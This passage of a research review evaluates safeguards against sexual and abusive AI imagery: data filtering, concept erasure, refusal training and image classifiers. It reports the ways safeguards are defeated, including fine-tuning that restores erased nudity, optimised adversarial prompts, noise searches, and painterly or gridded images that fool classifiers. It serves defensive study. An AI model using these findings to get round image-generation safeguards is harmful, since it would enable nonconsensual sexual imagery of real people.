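A more realistic proxy would help, but it would need bigger models, because a small model may fail at a complicated concept even without filtering. Researchers would also have to know which features of a picture matter to offenders, and there is little recent work on that.

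### Filtering out unsafe adult content

Removing images of children from training data does not protect a woman whose colleague wants to generate a nude picture of her. The most relevant experiment for her case is in *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), whose first author works partly at Black Forest Labs, a company that makes image generators.

They trained the same model several times on about eight million pictures, most or all of them AI-generated, and varied only the share that a classifier had labelled unsafe. "Unsafe" covered nine categories, including nudity, sexual content, violence and weapons. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to draw out unsafe pictures.

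| Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (the dataset as found) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Removing every picture labelled unsafe cut unsafe output by about a fifth compared with training on the unfiltered dataset. About 1% of the pictures each model produced from the 1,000 ordinary prompts were unsafe, with or without filtering.

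Filtering affected nudity and sexual content more than any other category. Nudity made up 27.9% of the unsafe training pictures in the original dataset and accounted for 1.8 of the 4.1 percentage points that those pictures added to unsafe output. Weapons made up 37.5% of the pictures but accounted for only 0.8 points. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to see nudity to draw it well, whereas whether a scene is hateful depends more on context. Filtering probably reduces sexual imagery by more than the overall fifth. The filtered model's 16.6% rate of unsafe output covers everything from weapons to disasters, so it doesn't measure how often the model draws sexual pictures.

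Friedrich and colleagues investigated why the fully filtered model still produced unsafe pictures. To test whether the filter had missed some, they rebuilt the dataset using only pictures that four separate classifiers all passed, but the unsafe share fell only to 13.6%. To test whether the AI-generated training pictures were responsible, they used 1.5 million real web pictures, filtered the original way, and the share rose to 23.1%. Replacing the component that processes the prompt with one trained to avoid unsafe meanings gave the lowest share, 9.6%. They attribute much of the remaining unsafe output to the model's ability to build unsafe pictures out of safe parts, the same weakness that Creţu and colleagues set out to study.

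Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to get weaker as datasets grow, because the number of missed pictures grows too. But when Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a dataset of one million instead of eight million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. With the amount of training held fixed, unsafe output depended on the proportion of unsafe pictures rather than their number. The results for children also fit this explanation. After filtering, children appeared in roughly 0.6% of the general web pictures and 2% of the pictures with faces, and the model trained on the pictures with faces was easier to misuse. The two datasets also differed in content, however, so this comparison can't settle whether proportion is what matters. If it is, a commercial developer with a good detector may get more protection than Creţu and colleagues predict.

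The experiments also differ in the side effects they found. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality, but they had good reason to expect little because they removed only 1.2% of their pictures, while the filter for children removed 27%. They also relied on scores averaged over thousands of pictures, the kind of measure that failed to detect the disappearance of playgrounds. They did not check the harmless subjects closest to what they had removed, such as swimwear, breastfeeding or classical sculpture.

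The evidence from released models is weaker but points in a similar direction. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) links the filtered training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0 to less sexual use, but says design changes or users' tastes may also have contributed. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight generators released between 2022 and early 2026. Unsafe output overall rose by about six percentage points a year while nudity stayed flat, which would be consistent with developers filtering sexual images and little else.

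Neither experiment tested video models or the editing of uploaded photographs. Editing is the usual way to make a sexual image of a private person. The uploaded photograph already supplies the victim's face, so filtering the training data could help only by making the generated body less convincing. Friedrich and colleagues also used no nonconsensual imagery, and they warn against treating their results as evidence about it.

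### How long filtering lasts

Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned their models as an attacker would, on what the developer had removed. Friedrich and colleagues instead fine-tuned as a developer might before release, on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe. The fully filtered model's unsafe output still rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It remained safer than the models trained on more unsafe data, but by a smaller margin. The extra training may have made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic, including the unsafe ones. A developer could lose much of the benefit of filtering without noticing unless it repeated its safety tests after every round of training.

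*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a paper on the harms of such material, cites more hopeful work by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues as showing that careful data filtering makes models harder to tamper with, even by fine-tuning. That work was on language models, which may explain why its results differ so much from those for images. Relearning a technical subject could take a great deal of specialised text, while a model that already draws people well may need only a modest number of pictures to learn a new kind. No experiment described here compares the two directly. Creţu and colleagues also used a single fixed recipe to fine-tune their filtered models, so it is unclear how much less fine-tuning would have been enough.

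## Experiments on safety training and removing concepts from models

Filtering has to happen before training. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, report that Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developer filtered out explicit images, took 150,000 hours of processor time to train. A developer who finds out afterwards that a model generates sexual images would much rather alter the finished parameters than filter the data and retrain. Their method for doing so, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), makes 1,000 small updates and needs no training images. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) reports that ESD took 43 minutes.

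### Steering a model away from a concept

ESD uses what the model already knows about a concept as training material. The developer supplies a word for the concept, such as "nudity", and makes two copies of the model. One copy stays frozen while the developer edits the other:

1. The edited copy starts to generate a picture of the concept and stops partway, leaving a noisy picture *x*.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in *x* twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with an empty prompt.
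3. The program combines the two predictions into a target and adjusts the edited copy so that its own prediction, given the concept's name, moves closer to that target.

The target is

ε(*x*,∅) − η[ε(*x*,*c*) − ε(*x*,∅)]

Here ε is the frozen copy's prediction of the noise, *c* is the concept's name, ∅ is the empty prompt and η sets the strength of the removal. (The network also receives the noise level, which the formula leaves out.) The part in square brackets is what the concept's name adds to the prediction. Ordinary generation exaggerates this difference to make the picture follow the prompt, whereas ESD subtracts it. If the frozen copy predicts 3 for some point in the picture with an empty prompt and 5 with the concept's name, the target is 1 when η is 1, and −3 when η is 3.

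ESD derives the formula by aiming for a model in which the probability of a picture is proportional to P(*x*)/P(*c*|*x*)^η, where P(*x*) is the picture's original probability and P(*c*|*x*) is the probability the original model assigns to the concept, given the picture. If two pictures were equally likely before, and the probability of the concept is 100% for the first and 1% for the second, then with η at 1 the second becomes 100 times as likely as the first.

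The developer must also choose which parameters to change. Cross-attention layers let the prompt's words influence the image. Changing only these layers makes the removal depend on the word being in the prompt, which suits an artist's name. But nudity often appears when the prompt doesn't mention it, so Gandikota and colleagues changed the other layers to remove it.

### Rewriting the link between words and pictures

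Closed-form editing replaces the thousand small updates with one calculation. In cross-attention, the model turns each prompt into lists of numbers and multiplies them by matrices. The results determine which regions of the picture each word affects and what it contributes there. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) looks for a new matrix *W* that makes this sum as small as possible:

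Σ‖*Wcᵢ* − *vᵢ*‖² + Σ‖*Wcⱼ* − *W*ₒₗ𝒹*cⱼ*‖²

Each *cᵢ* is the list of numbers for a concept to remove, and *vᵢ* is the output the developer wants instead, such as the output for a harmless substitute. Each *cⱼ* is the list for a concept to keep, and *W*ₒₗ𝒹 is the original matrix. The left-hand sum redirects unwanted words, and the right-hand sum penalises changes to the outputs for concepts to keep. Because every term is a square, setting the derivative to zero gives the best *W* directly.

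Closed-form editing is fast and can handle many concepts together. It also suits newer designs, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) classes it as independent of the generator's architecture. According to the same paper, MACE, which can remove up to 100 concepts, does not work on generators that build a picture piece by piece. Closed-form editing may not help when nudity appears without the prompt asking for it, because it works by redirecting the word "nudity".

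Some developers retrain the text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into numbers. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), they can then reuse the retrained encoder in other generators built with the same original encoder, but retraining needs a large, carefully chosen dataset.

### Preferences and refusals

Preference training teaches a model which of two pictures to favour. For each prompt the developer collects a safe picture and an unsafe one, adds noise to both, and measures how well the model predicts the noise in each. A frozen copy provides the baseline. Let *e* be the trained model's squared error on a picture minus the frozen copy's error. One common training loss is

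−log σ(β[*e*(unsafe) − *e*(safe)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls when the model gets better at the safe picture or worse at the unsafe one.

Pairs of safe and unsafe images can teach a model distinctions that a single word cannot, such as the difference between a beach scene with swimwear and the same scene with nudity. But the developer has to hold the unsafe images, which generally rules the method out for CSAM. Even legal adult material raises a problem of consent. *Video Deepfake Abuse* notes that some research datasets contain sexual images collected without permission.

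A developer can also replace the pairs with a score. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats concept removal as optimising a reward. If the reward comes from an automatic nudity classifier, the model may learn to make pictures that fool the classifier, so the developer also needs people to check the results.

Refusal training applies to the language model in a chatbot that can also generate images. The developer pairs each of a set of requests with the desired response and trains the model to reproduce those responses. For example, an instruction to undress the woman in an uploaded photograph is paired with a refusal, and a request to change the background with the edited picture. The examples have to include permitted requests that resemble forbidden ones, or the model will learn to refuse permitted requests too.

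Unlike concept removal, refusal can depend on context. A model without the concept of nudity cannot produce a useful anatomy drawing, but a chatbot can agree to make one and still refuse to edit a colleague's photograph to show them naked. It can consider the photograph, the instruction and the earlier conversation together, and the chatbots in Ren's experiment reliably followed an explicit rule about permission. However, the system can still generate the prohibited image, so the safeguard depends entirely on the language model recognising the request.

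### Better understanding helps both sides

A model must be able to interpret a euphemism before it can either refuse the request or draw what the euphemism means, and its training determines which it does.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a model understands prompts better and nothing stops it from complying. The researchers compared two recent versions of Stable Diffusion with five open models that combine a language model with image generation. They turned off all external filters and had each model produce ten pictures for each of 1,184 prompts meant to draw out sexual, violent, hateful or other unsafe content.

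On a set of long, descriptive prompts, an automatic classifier flagged 28% and 20% of the pictures from the two Stable Diffusion models, compared with 30% to 61% for the other five models. When Leng and colleagues translated these prompts into Chinese, the Stable Diffusion rates fell to zero because those models could not follow the instructions. Three of the language-based models still had rates of 18% to 24%.

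Much of the older design's apparent safety came from its failure to produce usable pictures. On 50 prompts with complicated wording, 80% and 66% of the pictures from the two Stable Diffusion models were damaged, often showing meaningless pixels or garbled text, while no other model exceeded 4.5%. Replacing the unsafe words with harmless ones barely changed these rates, so a safety mechanism wasn't causing the damage. The classifier had labeled 99.4% of the damaged pictures from the unsafe prompts as safe.

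Leng and colleagues' results suggest that upgrading a generator's language abilities is likely to increase unsafe output unless refusal training improves too. The team did not study refusals, so its results cover only half of the trade-off.

### What removal does to everything else

Most papers on removing nudity use the Inappropriate Image Prompts benchmark, or I2P, which has 4,703 text prompts, many of which never mention nudity. Researchers generate a picture for each prompt and use a detector called NudeNet to find exposed body parts. In tests by Gandikota and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 such pictures, version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417, and the ESD model produced 134. On this measure, editing the finished model reduced nudity more than filtering the training data did, although the two Stable Diffusion versions also differ in other ways.

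Stronger removal does more damage to unrelated images. Gandikota and colleagues used models with different values of η to generate images of ten kinds of ordinary object, including churches, golf balls and French horns, and checked whether a classifier still recognised the objects.

| Strength of removal (η) | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
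| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising η from 1 to 10 removes about half of the remaining nudity but makes the loss of accuracy on unrelated objects about five times as large.

They also removed each of the ten objects in turn. On average, recognition of the removed object fell from 78% to 13%, but recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78% to 63%. The classifier still recognised 54% of churches after their removal, because the model had mostly stopped generating crosses, their most distinctive feature, but still generated the buildings.

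The usual image-quality check does not detect this kind of damage, just as it did not detect the missing playgrounds in the filtering experiments. Lower scores are better, and ESD at its weakest setting scored 13.7, slightly better than the unedited model's 14.5. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that this is because the comparison photographs contain no nudity. If so, the check also cannot measure damage to the permitted pictures most at risk, such as life drawings, medical illustrations and breastfeeding. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) used a more demanding test, which removes the explicit word from a prompt and checks whether the model still draws the rest.

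The nudity count depends on which body parts are included. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used NudeNet to count nine categories, including exposed armpits and bellies, so a model could improve its score by generating people in clothes that cover those areas. The count also depends on how confident the detector must be before it counts a picture. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that one method left signs of nudity in 9.27% of pictures at a threshold of 0.5, and a lower threshold could raise that figure but not reduce it. Removal rates from papers that use different thresholds or categories are therefore not comparable.

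### Low scores from broken models and single tries

A concept-removal method can score well on nudity tests by damaging the model's ability to generate images in general. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* reports that two rival methods let through only 4.2% and 5.3% of adversarial attacks, apparently the best results in the comparison. It leaves both out of its ranking because they achieved those rates by removing too much and wrecking the model.

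*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), which builds protection for chosen images into an open-weight model, reports a similar result. Two stripped-down versions of the method kept a high protection score through twenty rounds of attack, but one of them could no longer reconstruct unprotected images, so its high score reflected general damage to the model. A nudity score therefore means little without an image-quality score and, preferably, a check of the images themselves.

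Many tests also give the model only one try per prompt. To show how fragile such tests are, *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* used 200 nudity prompts to compare a test with one picture per prompt against one with twenty, or 4,000 pictures per method. If a prompt produces nudity 5% of the time, one picture has a 5% chance of revealing the failure, while twenty independent pictures have a 64% chance. The researchers also had people check 2,000 pictures for each of ten methods, because subtle textures can mislead an automatic classifier.

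### Suppressed or never learned

Later experiments contradict the claim by Gandikota and colleagues that ESD removes concepts permanently, so that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) searched for starting noise from which an edited model would reproduce pictures of the removed concept. If the model had lost the concept, such noise should either not exist or be extremely unlikely to come up at random. Across many removal methods and several kinds of concept, the search found noise that could plausibly come up at random and that gave high-quality pictures. The methods had blocked the usual path from text to picture but left the model able to draw the concept.

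Fine-tuning on something unrelated provides even simpler evidence. Li, Xiong and colleagues removed the concept of guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods. They then fine-tuned each model for 200 steps on four pictures of a dog, as a pet owner might. These are the results for five of the methods with one common fine-tuning technique:

| Method | Attack success before → after | With optimised adversarial prompts, before → after |
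|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 20% → 51% |
| Unified Concept Editing (closed-form) | 8% → 10% | 36% → 48% |
| Co-Erasing (uses pictures as well as text) | 0% → 14% | 10% → 48% |
| ResAlign (designed to survive fine-tuning) | 4% → 8% | 36% → 56% |
| SHACE (their own) | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |

Pictures of a dog contain no information about guns, so the ability to draw guns must have survived the removal. Someone who only wanted portraits of a pet could weaken the safeguard without meaning to. On another adversarial test, however, ESD's failure rate fell from 47% to 24% after the same fine-tuning.

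Relearning tests that use examples of the removed concept are harder to interpret. In the experiments by Creţu and colleagues, a model that had never seen a certain cartoon character learned to draw it after fine-tuning on pictures of it. Similarly, an edited model that produces nudity again after fine-tuning on nude pictures may have kept the knowledge or learned it afresh. Researchers can distinguish the two by comparing how quickly the edited model and a model that never had the concept learn it.

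It is still unclear whether filtering or concept removal lasts longer in the same image generator. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, removed Van Gogh's style from a model with ESD, but fine-tuning on 20 pictures in that style brought it back within 100 steps. They concluded that, for an attacker, this was essentially no harder than fine-tuning a model with nothing removed. They did not test a model whose developer had filtered the style out of the training data. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *PATRONUS*, included Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developer had filtered its training data for nudity, in their prompt tests but not in their fine-tuning tests.

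Some recent work does not address relearning. *TEA* (2026), which removes nudity from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 by retraining its text encoder, considers only attackers who change their inputs. That is reasonable for a closed-weight model whose operator offers no fine-tuning, but the results are little help in judging the safety of a model that anyone can download.

### Making relearning slower

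The methods that take relearning seriously train the model against a future attacker. Abdalla and colleagues alternate between two kinds of update:

- On explicit pictures, the program increases the model's error in predicting noise. It also pushes the signals inside the network towards random noise, because a model can give bad output while useful information survives in its inner layers.
- On safe pictures, the program carries out ordinary training so that the model keeps its other abilities.

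Researchers tested GIFT, a defence against relearning removed concepts, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 40 explicit pictures, using some to build the defence and the rest to attack it. An ESD model quickly recovered explicit content. The GIFT model still produced noisy or failed pictures at 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps, and it could still learn harmless subjects. An earlier method, IMMA, had also blocked relearning, but it damaged the model's ability to learn anything else.

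*Video Deepfake Abuse* summarises this as resistance to "up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning". The evidence for that number is thin because Abdalla and colleagues show only sample pictures and give no rate of nudity, so it is hard to know how often the defence failed. Their tests on art styles do include measurements over time, and in those GIFT completely blocked Van Gogh's style only until about step 600. After that, the model produced near-copies of the attacker's training pictures but still couldn't apply the style to a new subject. This counts as partial protection, since copies of old pictures are of little use to someone who wants new ones. The researchers say that the method does not guarantee immunity, and they tested it on one concept at a time.

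Patronus, a method by Li, Pang and colleagues, combines two defences. First, they retrained the decoder, which expands the compressed picture to full size at the end, to output a blank when the compressed picture is unsafe. This works like an output classifier built into the model's parameters, so a user can't simply switch it off. Second, they trained the model to resist fine-tuning on unsafe pictures. In each round, they fine-tuned a temporary copy on such pictures for 20 steps, measured how much unsafe ability had come back, and changed the real model so that the same attack would recover less. They also continued training the real model on harmless pictures.

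Patronus did very well against attacks that used only prompts. Li, Pang and colleagues ran 931 sexual prompts from I2P five times each and counted a prompt as successful if human judges found at least one of the five pictures unsafe. The success rate was 40% for the original model, 9% for ESD and 3% for Patronus. With a stronger set of prompts optimised by computer, the rates were 85%, 28% and 1%. Patronus wrongly blocked about 1% of harmless prompts and hardly changed the standard quality score.

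Patronus also resisted fine-tuning with fewer than 2,000 unsafe pictures and 500 iterations. Beyond that, it occasionally produced unsafe pictures. ESD failed after about two iterations and another method, SafeGen, after about ten. The researchers calculate that an attacker needs ten times the data and 25 times the computation to defeat Patronus.

The comparison is probably too harsh on ESD, because Li, Pang and colleagues used the version that changes only cross-attention, which its inventors recommend for artists' names and not for nudity. The fine-tuning test also measured how closely images matched their prompts instead of counting unsafe images. That is a reasonable proxy when the defence returns blank images, but a less direct one when a model returns an ordinary clothed figure.

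SHACE, a method by Li, Xiong and colleagues, requires less computation. They found that fine-tuning leaves some attention heads, small units within the attention layers, almost unchanged. Their method preserves 30 of these stable heads and removes the concept by changing the remaining parameters. After fine-tuning on the dog pictures, the model's success in drawing guns rose from 0% to 6% with this precaution and from 0% to 34% without it. They acknowledge that no method of this kind, including theirs, can guarantee protection against someone who deliberately retrains the model on the removed concept.

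Creţu and colleagues wanted an attack to take about as long as training a new model, but a few hundred or a few thousand steps of fine-tuning takes more like minutes or hours. That delay may still stop a teenager with no technical skill, but one skilled member of a community can do the fine-tuning and share the resulting file. All of these relearning tests also used versions of Stable Diffusion whose unprotected parameters are already public, so the protection would matter only for a new model that the developer never releases without it.

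### From nudity benchmarks to a private person's photograph

A perfect score on I2P, with no loss of quality, would be little evidence that a removal method protects a woman whose classmate uploads her photograph to an editing tool.

I2P consists of text prompts, so the model draws either invented people or people whose names it was trained on. The detector registers exposed body parts, but not whose body the picture appears to show or whether that person agreed, so it counts a nude of an invented figure the same as a nude of a classmate. A good score is evidence about one ingredient of nonconsensual sexual imagery, the ability to draw a nude body from a text prompt.

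Editing also depends on the model's ability to draw nude bodies, since the tool has to draw whatever the clothes covered. But the photograph already supplies the face, pose and lighting, so the model only has to fill in a region to match. A method that redirects the word "nudity" might therefore do little against editing, while one that makes the model worse at drawing nude bodies under any instruction has a better chance. This is a guess, because none of the nudity scores above came from editing an uploaded photograph. Some researchers have started to work on editing. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues on "anti-editing" concept removal, and *Beyond User-Side Defenses* tries to build protection for particular images into the model itself.

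Fine-tuning a model on someone's face teaches it that person's likeness and may also weaken the concept removal. Li, Xiong and colleagues repeated their gun test with a person in place of the dog. Attack success rose from 4% to 10% for ResAlign and from 0% to 4% for SHACE. If the same happens with nudity, a user who only meant to teach the model a face would also recover some of what the developer had removed. A realistic test would therefore involve fine-tuning the model on ordinary photographs of a consenting adult and then measuring nudity in its output.

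*Video Deepfake Abuse* notes that most of the research concerns still images, but it argues that the same algorithms are "equally applicable" to video diffusion models and cites a 2024 paper that removes concepts from text-to-video models. It also examines the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video models. Only the report for Cosmos devoted as much as a paragraph to safety fine-tuning, concept removal or resistance to tampering, and none reported testing whether the model's safeguards survive harmful fine-tuning.

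## Tests of prompt filters and image classifiers

Even if its image model can draw forbidden content, the operator of a closed service can screen requests and pictures with separate classifiers placed before and after the model. Users cannot remove these classifiers by fine-tuning. Most classifiers give each request or picture a score, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold raises the true positive rate, the share of forbidden items that the classifier catches. It also raises the false positive rate, the share of permitted items that the classifier wrongly flags.

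### Four designs

**Text classifiers** check the request before an image is generated. Some search for listed words, while others are language models trained on examples of permitted and forbidden prompts. They are fast and inexpensive to run, but they can miss even plainly worded requests. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) tested Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety on equal numbers of clean prompts and openly worded unsafe ones. The service classified 55.6% of them correctly, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

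**Detectors of exposed body parts** list each part they find in a picture, with a confidence score. The best known is NudeNet. Its results depend on the chosen body parts and confidence threshold, as in the tests of concept removal. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) used four labels at a threshold of 0.7. *SHIFT* (2026) used nine labels, including feet, at a threshold of 0.6, so a photograph of someone barefoot could count as nudity.

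**Embedding comparison** is the design of the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion. A network called CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, turns the finished picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for pictures with similar content. The checker compares the picture's embedding *x* with the stored embedding *c* of each sensitive concept, using the cosine similarity

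*x*·*c* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*c*‖)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If the similarity to any one concept exceeds the threshold, the checker blocks the picture. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) counts 17 stored concepts, while Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, count 20. Some related classifiers add a small trained layer that sorts CLIP embeddings into safe and unsafe.

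**Vision-language models** read text and pictures together and answer in words. The operator can give the model a written policy and ask whether the request, the uploaded photograph and the generated picture together break it. Meta's moderation model Llama Guard 4 accepts text alone or text mixed with pictures, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). Of the four designs, only this one can apply a rule such as "allow swimwear in advertisements, but never show the person from an uploaded photograph wearing it". It can be slow. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *PolicyShiftGuard* that Google's Gemini 3 Flash took about six seconds per decision, compared with 0.16 seconds for a small model they had trained for the job.

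### A million requests

How much a filter's errors matter depends on how rare abuse is. If very few of a million requests are abusive, a classifier with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% would catch about 95% of the abusive requests but also flag nearly 10,000 legitimate ones.

| | 3% of requests abusive | 0.1% of requests abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests | 30,000 | 1,000 |
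| Abusive requests that pass | 1,500 | 50 |
| Permitted requests blocked | 9,700 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 75% | 9% |

The share of flagged requests that are abusive is *pT* / [*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*], where *p* is the share of all requests that are abusive, *T* is the true positive rate and *F* is the false positive rate. When abuse is rare enough, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of permitted requests will flag far more of them than abusive ones.

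Whether 9% precision is good enough depends on how the flags are used. Blocking an image means a harmless user has to try again, and this happens with only one permitted request in a hundred. Suspending accounts or calling the police based on the same flags would affect about ten innocent requests for every abusive one.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 9,500 for 90% of flags to be right when 0.1% of requests are abusive. Adding a second check may be an easier way to reach 90%. If a reviewer with the same error rates checked the 10,940 flagged requests and made mistakes independently of the first check, about 1,000 flags would remain and 90% of them would be right, but the service would miss nearly 50 more abusive requests. That assumption of independence is optimistic, since a flesh-coloured dress could fool both checks.

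Very low error rates are also hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below one in 9,500, a tester must run about 28,000 permitted pictures without a false alarm. Data on nudification is much scarcer. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, built a detector of undressing edits from 103 before-and-after pairs, holding out 42 of the 206 pictures for testing. If half of those 42 were originals, even a perfect score would be consistent with a false positive rate as high as 13%.

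### Accuracy on sexual images

Most benchmarks report an F1 score, which combines precision (*P*, the share of flags that are correct) with the true positive rate (*T*) as 2*PT*/(*P* + *T*). A perfect classifier scores 1. F1 scores are only comparable within one dataset, because precision depends on how common unsafe pictures are. The hypothetical classifier above would score 0.84 when 3% of requests are abusive, but 0.16 when 0.1% are.

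Qu and colleagues collected about 10,000 pictures by searching LAION-5B and a gallery of AI-generated art for 158 unsafe keywords. They labelled 40% of the pictures unsafe. These are the F1 scores for the sexual category:

| Classifier | Design | Web images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Body parts | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | Embedding comparison | 0.83 | 0.73 |
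| NSFW_Detector | Trained layer on embeddings | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| MultiHeaded | Trained layer on embeddings | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| LLaVA | Vision-language model | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4V | Vision-language model | 0.87 | 0.83 |

NudeNet and NSFW_Detector were trained on real pictures and did worse on generated ones. MultiHeaded, trained on generated pictures, showed the opposite pattern. Qu and colleagues examined the errors and found that the classifiers often missed nudity in a painterly style and images made up of several small pictures in a grid. They then made painted and gridded versions of 17 sexual or violent pictures that the classifiers had recognised. The classifiers generally recognised fewer of these versions as the paint effect got stronger or the number of panels increased.

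The image labels are uncertain. Three of the researchers judged the images, and their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a classifier that disagrees with a label isn't always wrong. GPT-4V's overall F1 score across all unsafe categories also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 0.61 to 0.71 for the three prompts the researchers used.

Newer or larger models are not reliably better. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark and reported F1 scores on sexual images of 0.45 for a version of Llama Guard, 0.73 for Google's ShieldGemma 2 and 0.89 for a model they trained themselves. The much smaller Stable Diffusion checker beat Llama Guard with a score of 0.79, perhaps because Llama Guard started from a list of hazards in text.

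Leng and colleagues had two people label 400 generated pictures, then compared the labels with the output of three classifiers. OpenAI's Moderation API agreed with the human labels on 89.2% of the pictures, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier on 73.5% and Stable Diffusion's checker on 59.0%. The comparison is a little unfair to Stable Diffusion's checker, which concentrates on sexual content, because the pictures also included violence and hate.

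The measured accuracy of nudity detectors such as NudeNet depends heavily on the test images. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024), NudeNet flagged 95.8% of 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. But *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports that a nudity detector of the same kind caught only 68% to 73% of a hand-picked set of images with easily visible nudity, even though detecting a single exposed body part counted as success. An operator therefore can't assume that a published accuracy figure will hold for its own users' images.

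Classifiers also do worse against people who are trying to defeat them.

### Art, women's bodies and skin

False positives are not evenly distributed. Riccio and colleagues ran three open classifiers on 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had removed and on 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt. They treated all of these works as permitted.

| Share flagged as unsafe | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
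|---|---|---|---|
| Removed contemporary art | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| WikiArt nudes of women | 8.3% | 35.0% | 7.7% |
| WikiArt nudes of men | 5.5% | 35.7% | 4.5% |
| Pornography (should be flagged) | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

NudeNet and Private Detector, which comes from the dating app Bumble, wrongly flagged women significantly more often than men. Private Detector made the fewest mistakes on art, but only because it flags less nudity in general, as its low score on pornography shows. The classifiers flagged older art more often than recent art. OpenNSFW2, for example, flagged half of the female nudes from before 1800 and a fifth of those from 2000 onwards. The removed artworks are a hard test because a person or an automated system had already mistaken each of them for forbidden content.

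Early nudity filters measured how much of a picture was skin-coloured. According to Riccio and colleagues, these filters were sensitive to lighting and skin colour, and could misclassify people in bikinis, especially those with larger bodies. Modern classifiers don't count skin pixels, but it is hard to test whether they treat people equally. The image generators studied in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) showed women with a lot of bare skin, so the paper compared how often a nudity classifier flagged generated images of people by gender and race. A high rate for women could mean that the classifier is biased or that the generator drew women with fewer clothes.

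One way to separate the two would be to compare women and men who show equal amounts of skin. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) measures skin exposure as the share of the visible person that is bare skin, not counting the face. The paper also uses a newer classifier that grades pictures as neutral, low, medium or high instead of safe or unsafe, so an operator can set different limits for, say, an art site and a photo editor for schools.

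### Policies that differ between cultures

Some apparent errors are disagreements about the rules. Piao and colleagues had people label the same 62 pairs of pictures under five written policies. The labelers marked none of the pictures unsafe under the most permissive policy and 59% unsafe under the strictest, which forbade even a kiss. A fixed nudity classifier can match at most one of these policies. A vision-language model could in principle follow any of them, or a written rule against editing out a woman's hijab.

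Most models follow such rules badly. Song and colleagues paired 265 pictures with varying sets of policies, so that nearly every picture was allowed under some and forbidden under others. They calculated F1 and a policy shift score, which credits a model only when it handles the change of verdict correctly.

| | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
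| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| PolicyShiftGuard (their own, 7 billion parameters) | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| People | 0.90 | not measured |

Nudity was only one of seven categories, which also included violence, brands and private information, so the scores don't measure performance on sexual images alone. They do suggest that an operator can't rely on an off-the-shelf moderation model to follow its rules. Llama Guard 4 almost never changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed. The researchers' own model did much better after training on pairs of policies that required opposite verdicts on the same image.

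### The request and the photograph together

A good filter has to consider both the image and the instruction. Nudification requests usually pair a harmless photograph with a harmful instruction, but some users upload an intimate picture and ask only for sharper detail.

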